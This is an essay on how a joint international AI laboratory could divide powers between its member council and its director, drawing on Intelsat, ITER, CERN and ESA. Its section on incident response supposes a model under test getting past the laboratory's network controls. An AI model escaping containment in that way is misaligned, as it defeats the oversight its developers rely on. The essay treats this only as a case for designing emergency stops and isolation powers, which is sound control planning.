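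Forethought reports that Intelsat's committee took most of its decisions unanimously. Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and its network reached every continent in 1969.

COMSAT's position was also temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate permanent agreements later so that the interim ones would be signed quickly. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979.

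Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English, with a warning that many of the specifics are surely wrong. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would hold 15% between them, with the rest set aside for other countries and investors. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies could buy shares but not vote. Each country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors.

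The draft treaty does not provide for a director. Its section on management is a single sentence: "Intelsat for AGI contracts one or more companies to develop AGI." Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The closest equivalent to a director would be the chief executive of the contracted company, whom the company would presumably choose as it normally does. Member states could refuse to hire the company but would have no vote on who ran it.

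Most decisions would need only a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52%, could make them alone. It could therefore give the director binding instructions on any ordinary matter, whereas the heads of CERN, ITER, the IAEA and ESA are protected from instructions by a single government.

Major decisions would be harder to pass. According to Forethought's summary, they would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founding members. These decisions include which company to hire, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

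The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which might not constrain the United States at all. The nine founders hold 67% of the equity, including the United States' 52%. Until non-founders have votes, the United States therefore has about 78% of the votes and can take major decisions alone. Its share falls below two-thirds only when non-founders with more than 11% of the equity are voting. Anyone who borrows from this draft should use the rule in the summary.

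The list of major decisions doesn't include starting or stopping a training run, though a safety policy that the members adopt by a two-thirds vote might cover it. Forethought also proposes kill switches in the data centres, with access for the leaders of all the founding members, but the draft treaty doesn't include them. The proposal doesn't specify whether each leader could use the switches alone, which would let New Zealand shut the laboratory down, or whether all the leaders would have to agree, which would let the United States keep it running.

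The best argument for letting one state lead is that governments might agree to it. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and is unlikely to hand them over to a council that can outvote it. For its allies, a minority share may be better than no say. Intelsat's founders went from the American law to a signed agreement in only two years. A standing majority also prevents deadlock, because one government can decide when a manager urgently needs an answer.

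The allies might get better terms in a joint AI project than they did in Intelsat. Forethought points out that the United States depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. The allies could use this dependence to ask for a vote on who manages the project, which Intelsat's members had to wait years to get.

Waiting to replace the interim terms would be riskier with AI. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was willing to give up influence later in return for control at the start. Forethought accepts that the United States might not make the same trade if AI were going to increase its lead. Under the draft treaty, the interim terms could last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the laboratory would probably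 have made the most important choices about how to train AGI and what to use it for.

### An investor-owned company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Private investors would own much of such a company, so it wouldn't be a joint AI laboratory, but governments could take part in it without setting up a council.

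The company would choose its own products, customers and prices. The host government (the United States in the main example) could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company. Other governments could buy shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. They could also regulate what the company sold in their own markets and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

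The head of a company like this could be very hard to remove. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests that the last class might go to key parties as founder shares. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A founder who held that 1% and also ran the company could choose the board that supervises them. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread.

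Under this arrangement, most governments would face a strong director and a council far removed from them. The host government would have more power than the others, but mainly to stop things. Bostrom doesn't claim high confidence in the model and offers it for comparison with the alternatives.

### Whether a joint laboratory is the right aim

Bostrom also doubts that an international organisation could run a frontier AI project. Many such organisations are slow, their treaties can take a long time to negotiate, and none was running a frontier project in mid-2025. Even with a sensible council and a well-written mandate for its director, a joint laboratory might be irrelevant if private companies had overtaken it.

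A successful laboratory could also give a few people control of an extremely powerful technology. Forethought lists the abuse of concentrated power among the disadvantages of an international project, along with less innovation than regulated private companies would produce. Its 2025 report leaves open whether AGI development should be centralised at all.

In reply, Forethought compares the project with its realistic alternatives. A purely American government project would concentrate power even more, and no other country could check it. Private companies would probably race each other. An international project with a monopoly could slow down, and even a pause of a few months at a dangerous moment might be very valuable. Forethought tentatively prefers the international project.

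This reply works only for a laboratory with a monopoly, or at least a long lead. EFAI and CFG's laboratory would have neither, so a pause by them wouldn't slow anyone else. CFG defends its laboratory on other grounds, mainly that it would take on research that companies and universities neglect and make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers. This more modest case answers the objection better, because a laboratory can do useful research without being ahead of everyone.

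The director's powers should also depend on whether the laboratory has a monopoly. If private companies compete with it, the members can compare its results with the companies' results, and a director who chooses badly will mostly waste money. The members can give the director a lot of freedom, and probably have to, since a slow laboratory would soon fall behind. If the laboratory has a monopoly, there are no competing results to reveal its mistakes, so the members have much more reason to keep control of decisions about releasing models and who can use them, even if that slows the laboratory.

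## Deciding who runs the laboratory day to day

On paper, ITER's director had more authority than the heads of CERN, ESA or the IAEA. Yet by early 2014 the reactor's completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and its estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to Science (2014). Much of the trouble arose because the director was responsible for the reactor but other people controlled its parts.

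### Seven agencies building one reactor

Nuclear Engineering International reports that about nine-tenths of the members' contributions to ITER are in kind. Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director in March 2015, described the arrangement in *Nature* that year. Each member has a procurement centre, called a domestic agency, which is legally independent of ITER's headquarters. Headquarters approves the design and signs an agreement with an agency for each package of work. The agency then holds its own tender and chooses the manufacturer. When the component arrives, headquarters has to fit it into the reactor and make sure the whole machine is safe.

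The director could therefore specify a magnet in great detail but could not choose the factory that made it or move the order to another one when that factory fell behind.

Members wanted it this way because their own companies would learn to build fusion reactors, which might one day be a lucrative business. But the arrangement was expensive. Six countries made superconducting cable for the magnets. European and Korean firms shared the vacuum vessel, the doughnut-shaped steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, and each side had its own methods and tolerances. Any change to the vessel affected other components, and Bigot put the cost of the resulting back-and-forth at tens of millions of euros. When something went wrong, members argued about who should pay. In June 2013 a dispute over the design stopped work on the reactor's foundations, and Science reported that work took eight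 months to restart.

### Motojima's request and Madia's report

Osamu Motojima, a Japanese physicist who became director in 2010, did not fully control his headquarters either. The council elected one deputy from each member, according to ITER's *Council takes important technical and managerial decisions* (2013). Each deputy ran a large department and, Bigot writes, served as an official representative of that member. A deputy who rejected a faulty component from home would have been rejecting the work of the government they represented. The mix of nationalities among senior managers, and among the staff as a whole, had to match the members' shares of the funding.

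When the domestic agencies clashed with headquarters, they also sometimes put pressure on it through their delegates to the council, according to Science. The treaty's ban on instructions from single governments gave Motojima little protection, because the pressure came through the council, which he answered to.

In November 2013, ITER's council received the management assessment that the ITER Agreement requires every two years (ITER, 2013). William Madia, who had run two American national laboratories, led the assessment with two other Americans. It made 11 recommendations, including a new director, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). Madia's team called ITER's leadership weak and warned that the project "could drift out of control". The team also criticized the council for letting politics sway its votes and acting only when every member agreed, and urged it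 to behave like a board of directors.

Three weeks later, at a conference in Washington, Motojima asked the council for "more authority and flexibility" in *Status Report of the ITER Project* (2013). He had already begun to centralise the management of construction. His slides show why he wanted more power. The project had reached only about 52% of the milestones planned for the previous year. But the slides also show that headquarters had already signed agreements for about 85% of the value of the components, so the request came too late to change who made them. The council had also just read that its director was weak, which made it a bad time to ask for a stronger mandate.

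ITER (2014) announced that the council had met in extraordinary session in February 2014 and unanimously approved reforms in response to all of the recommendations. The council endorsed Motojima's own reorganisation only temporarily. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, to little effect. Robert Iotti, the American engineer who had become the council's chair in January 2014, said the difference was that the council now meant to act. The council also had a new reason to act, because the senator in charge of the American energy budget was threatening to delete the $150 million that the government had requested for ITER.

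### Whether Motojima could have refused

Motojima and Iotti disagreed about how much power the director already had. Motojima told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people to key posts without regard to nationality. Iotti said Motojima had that ability but was not always willing to resist political pressure. Each had a reason to favor his own account, since Motojima was losing his job and Iotti spoke for the council that had elected the deputies.

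Who chooses the laboratory's managers probably depends on the post. The treaty gave Motojima the right to propose deputies, so he could have blocked a weak one, but the post would then have stayed empty rather than opening to better candidates from other countries. When India's deputy post was vacant in November 2013, he said he hoped to have an Indian candidate as soon as possible, so he evidently accepted that the post was India's to fill.

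Iotti's argument is stronger for the lower posts, which the director fills alone, though Motojima still had to consider the balance of nationalities. People who had worked closely with ITER officials told Science that Motojima met daily with a group of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. If so, he was badly placed to tell governments that nationality shouldn't matter. But Iotti conceded that Motojima could not control some of the obstacles he faced, and that the members had agreed to the inefficiencies from the start.

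Both versions point towards a rule in the mandate that no post belongs to any member. Otherwise the director has to resist each government separately, over one post after another, and will give way on some of them.

### What Bigot asked for and got

Bigot had watched ITER's problems for years as France's representative to the project. He agreed to become director on the condition that the job carry "full authority over the whole project". He also asked for an action plan and a pledge of support from the members, according to the minutes of an American fusion advisory committee, FESAC (2016). ITER (2015) reported that the council appointed him on 5 March 2015, a few months before Motojima's term was due to end, and endorsed his plan.

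According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015), he received four things:

- He could make any technical decision that he believed was in the project's interest.
- A new Executive Project Board brought him together with the heads of the seven domestic agencies. If an agency head disagreed with him about a change, the dispute went to the council, which had to settle it quickly.
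- A reserve fund let him pay for changes at his own discretion. Previous directors had controlled very little money of this kind and had to ask the council for more.
- He could choose his senior officials on merit. Only his two deputies needed the council's approval.

The board and the fund together solved the problem of long disputes over design changes. If a new physics result meant that a Korean component had to change, the Korean agency would want compensation, and another agency might deny that the change was necessary. Iotti said such arguments used to drag on for months, and Bigot told the American advisory committee that ITER cost about $1 million a day. The board brought together the people who controlled the components at least once a month, and the fund gave the director money to pay for the changes.

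These powers were still narrower than "full authority" suggests. Bigot thought a reserve should equal about 20% of fabrication costs, but he expected to get "several percent". The domestic agencies kept their separate legal status and their contracts. He said in an interview that he considered them departments of ITER and that their heads agreed (ITER, 2015), but he needed their agreement because the treaty had not changed.

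Bigot also had better timing than Motojima, who asked for more power three years into the job. Bigot asked before he accepted it, when the council needed a new director and some American senators wanted to leave the project. Anyone offered the top job at a joint AI laboratory should probably also ask for more power before accepting.

### Whether a stronger director worked

The early results looked good. At a council meeting in 2017, the members confirmed that ITER had met all its approved milestones for 2016 and 2017 (Fusion Power Associates, 2017). The US Department of Energy recommended staying in the project and praised its management since Bigot's arrival, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016). But the department's *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) made that support conditional on further management reforms,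 so the department did not think the new powers were enough.

In 2016 ITER expected to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2025. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reports that by 2020 its leaders were warning that they would miss that date. Late in 2021, tests revealed a leak in the thermal shield, which protects the cold magnets from heat. Engineers traced it to cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in the cooling pipes. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping and had to lift a section of the reactor back out of the pit. The joining surfaces of the vessel's sectors were also misaligned.

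In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator halted assembly before ITER could begin welding the vessel together. Claessens (2022), a former ITER press officer turned critic, alleged serious mismanagement at headquarters and said that discussions had confirmed the regulator's concerns. His allegations don't prove that mismanagement caused the halt. Still, ITER's director is personally responsible for complying with French safety law, and no authority over the domestic agencies could force the regulator to approve assembly.

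Pietro Barabaschi, who became director after Bigot died in 2022, presented a new schedule in 2024. Under it, research operations will start in 2034, and use of the full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium, will follow in 2039, according to 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The start is nine years later than in the 2016 plan, and work with tritium is four years later. The two delays differ partly because the new plan has a more substantial first phase. Sözcü puts the extra cost at about €5 billion.

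Construction has gone better since then. The last of the vessel's nine sectors reached the site in October 2026. By the end of July workers had lowered six sector modules into the pit, almost half a year ahead of schedule, and ITER now hopes to install the last one in mid-2027. In November 2025 the council noted that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget for 2024 and 2025 (ITER, 2025). These comparisons use the 2024 schedule, which already allows for the earlier delays. ITER was also meeting all its milestones in 2017, three years before its leaders admitted that it could not meet the main date.

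Bigot's powers probably deserve some credit for getting the members to work together, and the vacuum vessel is the best evidence. In 2015 Europe was due to build seven of its sectors and South Korea two, but Europe eventually built five and Korea four, according to Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026). Under the old arrangements, two independent agencies might have argued for years before moving that much work. Marc Lachaise, who heads the European agency, says that his staff worked closely with headquarters and learned from Korea's experience. He may have been generous because he was celebrating a delivery, but cooperation seems to have improved since 2015, when the two sides had been duplicating each other's tests.

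It is much harder to say whether the powers sped up the reactor's construction, because the council changed its own behaviour at about the same time, the members adopted a new schedule, and the threat of an American withdrawal put pressure on them. The later failures do not show that a strong director was a mistake. The cracked pipes came from faults in bending, welding and silver plating. Closer control of manufacturers might have caught them, but Bigot never had that control because the agencies kept their contracts. ITER therefore tested a director with more power over disputes, money and senior staff, but only limited power over the factories.

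### From ITER to an AI laboratory

There is no direct evidence yet on how to divide a joint AI laboratory's daily decisions, so the allocation below is based on analysis. Its numbers are examples for a drafter to adjust.

ITER's council meets at least twice a year, according to ITER's *Governance*. A council that meets so seldom can control daily decisions mainly by setting limits in advance. The best limits are ones the director can apply without asking what they mean. "Consult the council on important contracts" is a bad limit, because someone can always say afterwards that a contract was important.

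### Hiring and pay

The director should choose nearly all the staff. A researcher with an offer from a company won't wait for the council to approve their appointment at its next meeting, and ITER shows the problems that arise when governments treat jobs as part of the return on their money.

Pay is more awkward because the laboratory would have to compete with companies, which pay the best AI researchers far more than governments pay almost anyone. It would struggle to hire them on civil-service salaries, but ministers would have to defend higher ones at home. The council could set the total payroll and the normal pay bands, then allow the director a fixed number of exceptions, say twenty. The director would decide who gets them and report the amounts each year. Governments could then object to the number of exceptions without discussing any particular researcher's salary.

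The council should have a say over one or two posts, most obviously the head of safety. ITER's council kept a similar say over the two deputies of Director-General Bernard Bigot. If the director can dismiss the head of safety without the council's consent, that person may hesitate to deliver bad news, so dismissal should require it.

National quotas could also come back through security vetting. A government that vets its own citizens can quietly keep out a researcher it dislikes, while a host that vets everyone has a veto over the whole staff. A common vetting standard would help, with decisions due within perhaps thirty days and appeals heard by a panel from several members.

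### Computing time

Training a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days would take 21.6 million of the 100 million chip-hours a year that EFAI's seven states plan to supply. If the states contributed equally and kept control of their shares, each would have about 14.3 million chip-hours. The director would then need at least two governments to agree before starting the run, and either could change its mind halfway through.

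The members would do better to pool their computing time and let the director divide it within the programme the council has approved, because plans change constantly. A run crashes, or a team that booked chips for March isn't ready until May. The council could let the director move up to 10% of the year's hours between programmes and require its approval for larger transfers. It could also forbid the director to take hours from safety research.

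A version of ITER's reserve fund would be useful here too. If every state put 5% of its hours into a common reserve, the director would have 5 million hours a year, or about 570 chips running day and night. That would be enough to repeat some failed experiments or investigate a fault. A reserve of 20%, the proportion Bigot wanted for ITER, would almost cover the 90-day run.

The members also need a reason to deliver on time. A state that misses its quota of computing hours should owe the laboratory enough cash to rent the missing hours elsewhere. The director could meet the heads of the national computing centres every two weeks to settle clashes, and any of them could appeal to the council. The mandate should say that the director's decision stands until the council rules, so that a centre can't delay a run just by appealing.

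### Supplier contracts

Speed matters here too, though less than with staff. A laboratory that takes six months to approve an order for chips may lose them to another buyer. The director also has less reason than the delegates to favour any one country's companies.

Usually the director needs the council's approval for contracts above a set sum. The sum must be high enough to exclude ordinary orders, and it should apply to the total ordered from one supplier over a year, so that a director can't avoid approval by splitting a large purchase into small ones. The council should also look at contracts that outlast the director's term, because they will bind the next director.

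For large contracts, the council could treat silence as consent. The director would send each contract to a small committee, and it would go ahead after ten working days unless the committee voted to stop it. That way, a few absent delegates could not delay a contract.

An independent panel should review any contract with a supplier that also helps to fund the laboratory, whatever its value. If EFAI ordered chips from AMD, one of its private partners, even a small order would raise questions. The review would also protect a director who honestly thinks the donor's product is best.

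### Access to model weights

The case for leaving decisions to the director is weakest for decisions about sharing a model's weights. The laboratory can correct most mistakes with staff or computing time, but it cannot take back weights once someone has copied them.

The director still needs to decide which employees can work with the weights, because the list changes whenever someone joins or leaves a project. Those decisions should follow rules the council adopted in advance. For example, no one, including the director, should be able to export a full copy alone. The system should record every access, and an auditor who reports to the council should check the records.

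The director should be able to cut off any user at once, including a member government, and explain the decision afterwards. If the director acts too hastily, the council can restore access the following week. But giving model weights to anyone outside the laboratory should require the council's approval every time.

Member governments will probably ask for copies of the model, particularly if they have paid for it. A director who depends on those governments for money will find it hard to refuse on personal judgment alone. Refusing would be easier under a rule that no member receives a copy without a council vote. The rule would also improve security, because if seven capitals held copies, a thief could steal the model from whichever one guarded it least carefully.

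### Responding to incidents

Suppose an engineer notices at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that a model under test has got past the laboratory's network controls. Someone has to disconnect it within minutes, and the council can't act that quickly. The director should have unconditional power to stop any run and isolate any system, and should be able to delegate it to the staff on duty.

The main objection is that a nervous director might stop work too often. Stopping everything for two weeks would lose about 3.8 million of EFAI's 100 million hours. That loss would matter, but EFAI could bear it, and developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume from the last one. A director who does nothing during a serious incident could do far more damage. The council can ask for an account within 24 hours and review the pattern of stops once a year.

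Restarting is the harder decision, because by then everyone will be impatient. If it required a two-thirds vote, a few governments could keep the laboratory shut, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. If the director could decide alone, he or she might give in to pressure to catch up. One compromise is to let the director restart once the head of safety and an outside evaluator have agreed in writing, unless two-thirds of all members vote against it.

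The host country's regulator may have its own view, and the council can't overrule it. ITER's recent experience is encouraging. In June 2026 the council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money, according to ITER (2026). The director of an AI laboratory should start talking to the regulator well before an incident and agree with it on what the laboratory has to show before it can restart.

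### Checking the director's decisions afterwards

A council can safely leave more to the director if someone checks the results. ITER's management assessor is a good model because the assessor examines the council as well as headquarters. However, ITER's assessments are two years apart, which is a long time in AI, so an annual assessment would suit an AI laboratory better.

The council would also have to act on the findings. The two assessments before Madia's were critical too, and the council did much less about them. It restricted the full text of his report to a few managers and delegates, and the public learned of the main criticisms only after someone leaked the executive summary. An AI laboratory's founding text could require the council to publish a summary and answer each recommendation within three months, including those about the council itself.

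## Deciding who sets the direction of research

A council that picks which models to train keeps most of the power, even if it leaves every daily decision to the director. The mandate therefore has to specify separately who chooses the research and who manages it. CERN and ESA divide that choice differently. CERN's members agree on a few very large machines and mostly let the laboratory choose the experiments, while ESA's members pay for most programmes one at a time.

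### How CERN chooses a project

CERN's biggest choices start with the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which the council updated in 2020 and 2026. The council launched the latest update in March 2024 and received the recommendations in December 2025, according to CERN's *European Strategy update reaches key milestone* (2025). The update drew on 263 written submissions, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026). The council adopted the update in Budapest on 22 May 2026.

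CERN's Scientific Policy Committee advises the council on research priorities and how to divide the effort. It chooses candidates "solely on the basis of scientific competence", according to CERN, and its appointed members serve a single four-year term under CERN's *SPC Terms of Reference* (2023). But the chairs of CERN's experiment committees also sit on it, and CERN's *members types* shows that the laboratory's research director appoints those chairs. The council's scientific advice therefore comes partly from people management chose.

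Under the CERN Convention, a new programme, such as a new accelerator, needs the votes of two-thirds of all members. The council must define the programme when it approves it, including the financial and administrative arrangements, and any later change to that definition needs the same majority. With 25 members, nine can block either a new programme or a change to an existing one. The director can therefore plan for years without worrying that a narrow majority will redesign the accelerator.

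A new accelerator needs the support of 17 governments, but the Director-General has discretion once the machine exists and physicists compete to use it. Committees of experts examine their proposals, such as a request for a beam for an antimatter experiment, and send recommendations to the Research Board, which has made the final decisions on experiments since 1976, according to CERN. The Director-General chairs the board, whose other members include the directors, the department heads and a staff representative. CERN's *membership criteria* lists no government delegates.

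The treaty also limits what the director and the council can choose. CERN may work only on high-energy particles and closely related research, and it must make its results generally available and have "no concern with work for military requirements". Changing any of these rules requires the consent of every member.

The council can still influence the research through the budget. In June 2010 it asked the management to cut costs in its five-year plan. The governments set the size of the cut, and the management proposed where to make it. The revised plan reduced the members' contributions by 135 million Swiss francs and protected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by slowing other programmes, according to *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010).

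### Who closed LEP

The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) occupied the 27-kilometre tunnel that now holds the LHC. CERN had planned to shut it at the end of 1999, but the council gave it one more year. Builders working on the LHC were due to break into the tunnel early in 2001.

In the summer of 2000, one of LEP's four experiments recorded three collisions that might have produced the Higgs boson, the last missing particle in the standard theory of particle physics. Another experiment recorded a similar collision in the autumn. Physicists measure such evidence in sigma, which expresses how unlikely chance alone would be to produce the result, and claim a discovery at five. LEP's evidence was below three, and many of its physicists asked to run the collider for another year.

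Luciano Maiani, then CERN's Director-General, had his LHC team work out the cost of another year. It came to about 120 million francs, partly because CERN would have to compensate the construction companies for waiting. He consulted three committees, and none of them could agree on an answer, according to Physics World. *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics*, in the New York Times, reported a rumour that one of them, the Research Board, had split nine to nine with one abstention. CERN would not confirm the rumour.

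Maiani and his fellow directors then decided to close LEP. Maiani and Roger Cashmore, who had been the research director, write in *Higgs10* (2022), "The decision was left to us." CERN announced the closure on 8 November, and *LEP shuts down after eleven years forefront research* (CERN, 2000) attributes the closure to the management.

Only the council could have stopped Maiani, and it had at least three chances. In *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), Maiani says that he offered to take the risk if the council paid the 120 million francs, and that it told him to find the money himself. On 17 November a committee of the council met to consider closing LEP. The committee supported him "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", according to CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001). The full council approved the closure in December.

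That phrase about consensus explains much of Maiani's strength. The existing plan already said that LEP would close in 2000, so he would win if the governments did nothing. His opponents needed a majority of the council, which could perhaps have ordered him to wait. Extra money needed two-thirds of those voting, and changing the programme's definition would have needed 14 of the 20 members CERN had then. If Maiani had wanted to keep LEP running, he would have had to ask for the votes and money himself. LEP therefore shows that a director can carry out an agreed plan against fierce opposition from scientists, but it is poor evidence that a director can change the plan.

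The timing also favoured Maiani. The management ordered dismantling to begin a few days after the committee's meeting, according to Swissinfo's *Scientists fail to block closure of particle accelerator*, although the full council had not yet voted. The vote probably wasn't too late to save LEP, since its main power line was still uncut in January. When Maiani discovered this that month, he threatened to go down into the tunnel and cut it himself.

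Whether Maiani judged the evidence well is a separate question. LEP's supporters calculated that if the signal was real, another year would raise it to about 5.3 sigma, according to the minutes in CERN (2000). Maiani expected the extra year to yield 3.5 to 4 sigma, delay the LHC and disperse its team. A fuller analysis the next spring put the combined evidence at only 2.3 sigma, and in 2012 the LHC found the Higgs at a mass beyond LEP's reach. He was right, but a council can't tell from the outcome alone whether a director judged well or was lucky.

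### The LHC's missing 850 million francs

Less than a year later, Maiani had to tell the council that the LHC would cost far more than planned. The problem dated from 1996, when the council approved the full machine and also cut CERN's budget by a total of 600–700 million francs over the construction period. Maiani recalls that everybody was happy and "essentially, everybody immediately forgot about the cut".

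In 2001 companies bid about 30% more than expected to make the LHC's magnets, and Maiani ordered a full estimate of the cost to finish. The machine would cost about 480 million francs, or 18%, more than planned. Computing, detectors and other items that nobody had properly costed raised the total overrun to 850 million. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) compares this with an original allotment of 2.6 billion, but the 850 million includes costs outside that allotment, so the machine had not become a third more expensive.

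Maiani made things worse in September by adding future research costs and presenting the finance committee with a total above 1 billion francs. The Dutch delegate told him to resign. He set up five internal task forces to find savings, and in November he apologised for failures of judgement and communication.

CERN (2001) describes the outside review that followed as the Director-General's own proposal, which the council approved in December. By Maiani's account, delegates had already discussed an outside review at length, and he accepted that it was necessary to restore their confidence, even if it put the management under external control. It seems that the council wanted the review and Maiani sensibly proposed it. Robert Aymar, then director of ITER, chaired the review committee and chose its other members from people the governments had nominated. The members included accountants and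 administrators as well as physicists.

The council also froze 53 million francs, 5% of CERN's 2002 budget, until the management produced a plan it could accept. In June 2002 the reviewers praised the LHC's design but found "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting, according to CERN (2002). The council accepted their recommendations and released the remaining 33 million francs.

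The council took back control. CERN had to adopt earned-value reporting, which compares the work a project has finished with the money it has spent, so that overruns show up quickly. The council started work on an independent audit committee and ordered the management to prepare a new long-term financial framework with the LHC as "the all-out priority" until 2007, according to CERN (2002). The management moved 500 million francs to the LHC and planned to shut two older accelerators for the whole of 2005, which would leave many physicists without a beam.

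To find the rest of the money, CERN delayed the LHC's start from 2005 to 2007 and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, and the council agreed to keep the budget constant for longer.

Most of the plan the council approved came from Maiani's task forces, and the council did not start choosing experiments itself. Maiani later wrote that the review mainly certified his proposals as sound. He had reason to think so, but the council also noted at the time that the review's recommendations agreed with those of the task forces. The lesson for an AI laboratory is that the council recovered control by withholding some money and demanding better figures, without needing to take over the science. The crisis also shows how late a council can learn of a problem, since five years passed between the forgotten cut and the bad news.

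### The next collider

CERN's members now have to decide whether to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a much larger successor to the LHC. The 2026 Strategy names the FCC's first stage, an electron–positron machine, as the preferred next flagship, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). The Council has not yet approved construction and plans to decide in 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*.

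The scientific case for CERN's next collider is further along than its funding. Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain* puts the first stage at 15 billion francs. Members' contributions should cover half. Mark Thomson, CERN's Director-General, hopes for €3 billion from the EU, and private donors have promised €860 million. About 4 billion francs is still missing. Germany, the largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU's budget for it. In late October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* still described difficult negotiations ahead.

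Thomson cannot approve the collider, but he and his predecessors have greatly influenced what the council will vote on. CERN and its partners ran a feasibility study with 1,500 experts after the 2020 Strategy. A rival idea with less preparation would have looked riskier even if it was better. The head of an AI laboratory could give a favourite project a similar advantage by using a small amount of computing time to test early versions, then showing the council results that no other project can match.

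Winning 17 votes does not guarantee the money either. The Convention requires each member to join at least one basic programme but otherwise lets it choose which programmes to join, and it pays only for those it joins. Germany could in principle vote for the collider without joining the programme or helping to pay for it.

### How ESA lets governments choose

Every ESA member pays for science but chooses among most of the other programmes, an arrangement that CERN also allows as a little-noticed option. ESA's council must consult a Science Programme Committee on anything that concerns the science programme, and the committee follows each mission from selection onwards. It is made up of government representatives, since each member state nominates its own, according to ESA.

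Ministers from ESA's member states meet every two or three years to start programmes, end them and pledge money. Under ESA's published council rules, a government normally has no vote on questions that concern only a programme it hasn't joined. The quorum for such questions is a majority of the participating states. In a programme with seven participants, four could hold a valid meeting and three of them could take an ordinary decision.

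When ministers met in Bremen in November 2025, they pledged a record total of about €22 billion, most of it for optional programmes. It is hard to tell from the total who chose the direction, because governments can change the director's priorities through how they divide their pledges. As a simplified example, suppose the director proposes a lunar lander and a set of navigation satellites, each costing €100 million, and thinks the lander matters more. If governments pledge €60 million for the lander and €130 million for the satellites, the director must shrink or drop the lander, while the satellites have money to grow. The governments have then reversed the director's priorities without giving an instruction or using the council to overrule the director.

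This is a reasonable way to run a space agency. Governments pay more willingly for things they want, and a member with no interest in the Moon can't prevent others from going. But work that benefits every member a little may not attract any of them enough to pay for it, so ESA requires all its members to fund its science programme. An AI laboratory would need to do the same for research on making models safe, because every member would benefit from the results whether or not it had paid.

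Optional funding can also weaken a compulsory programme without cutting it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing time and its core programme uses 60. If members then donate another 50 units, all tied to their own projects, the core keeps its 60 units but its share of computing time falls from 60% to 40%, and the best staff may drift towards the projects with more computing time. If members had to give the core one extra unit for every two they tied to their own projects, its share would rise to about 49%.

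### Why AI needs a different arrangement

Approving a particle accelerator settles most of the research for decades, because a machine that collides protons can do little else. The same cluster of AI chips can train a translation model one month and a model that finds software flaws the next. If an AI laboratory's council approves only the machines, as CERN's council largely does, it decides almost nothing about the research.

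AI priorities can also change faster than a council is scheduled to review them. A rival may publish a method that makes half the year's experiments pointless, or a test may reveal a fault in a model that the laboratory planned to build on. A 26-month strategy process is too slow, and even an annual programme will probably be out of date by the summer.

Some ordinary council rules would make this worse. For twelve months after ESA's council rejects a proposal, nobody can ask it to reconsider unless the majority required for the original decision agrees. The rule stops governments from reopening old arguments at every meeting. In an AI laboratory, it could delay a sensible project until the project no longer mattered, so a drafter should shorten the period or make an exception for new evidence.

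### Three ways to divide the choice

**The council approves each project.** Governments then know exactly what they are paying for, and a director can't quietly steer the laboratory towards a personal interest. This suits a laboratory with a few very large projects but works badly for one with many small ones. If the council met four times a year to consider forty projects, delegates who are not AI researchers would have to judge ten at each meeting. They would also be tempted to trade votes, backing another government's project in return for support for their own.

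**The council sets a mission, a budget and a list of prohibited work, and the director chooses freely within them.** CERN comes fairly close to this, with its treaty limits and its Research Board. The director can respond within days, and the council can spend its time on the limits. A great deal depends on how well the council writes those limits, because a mission such as "Advance trustworthy AI for the benefit of all members" would permit nearly any project. A better mission would rule some projects out, for example by restricting the laboratory to developing methods for testing and controlling general-purpose models, and to building only the models needed for that work.

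The list of prohibited research needs the same care. A rule against "dangerous research" is useless, because safety researchers study dangerous behaviour on purpose. A rule against training on restricted data about pathogens is better because an auditor can check it. The council may sometimes have to add a prohibition quickly, but a bare majority could abuse that power to stop a project it disliked. The mandate could let a simple majority impose a ban for three months and require two-thirds of all members to make it permanent.

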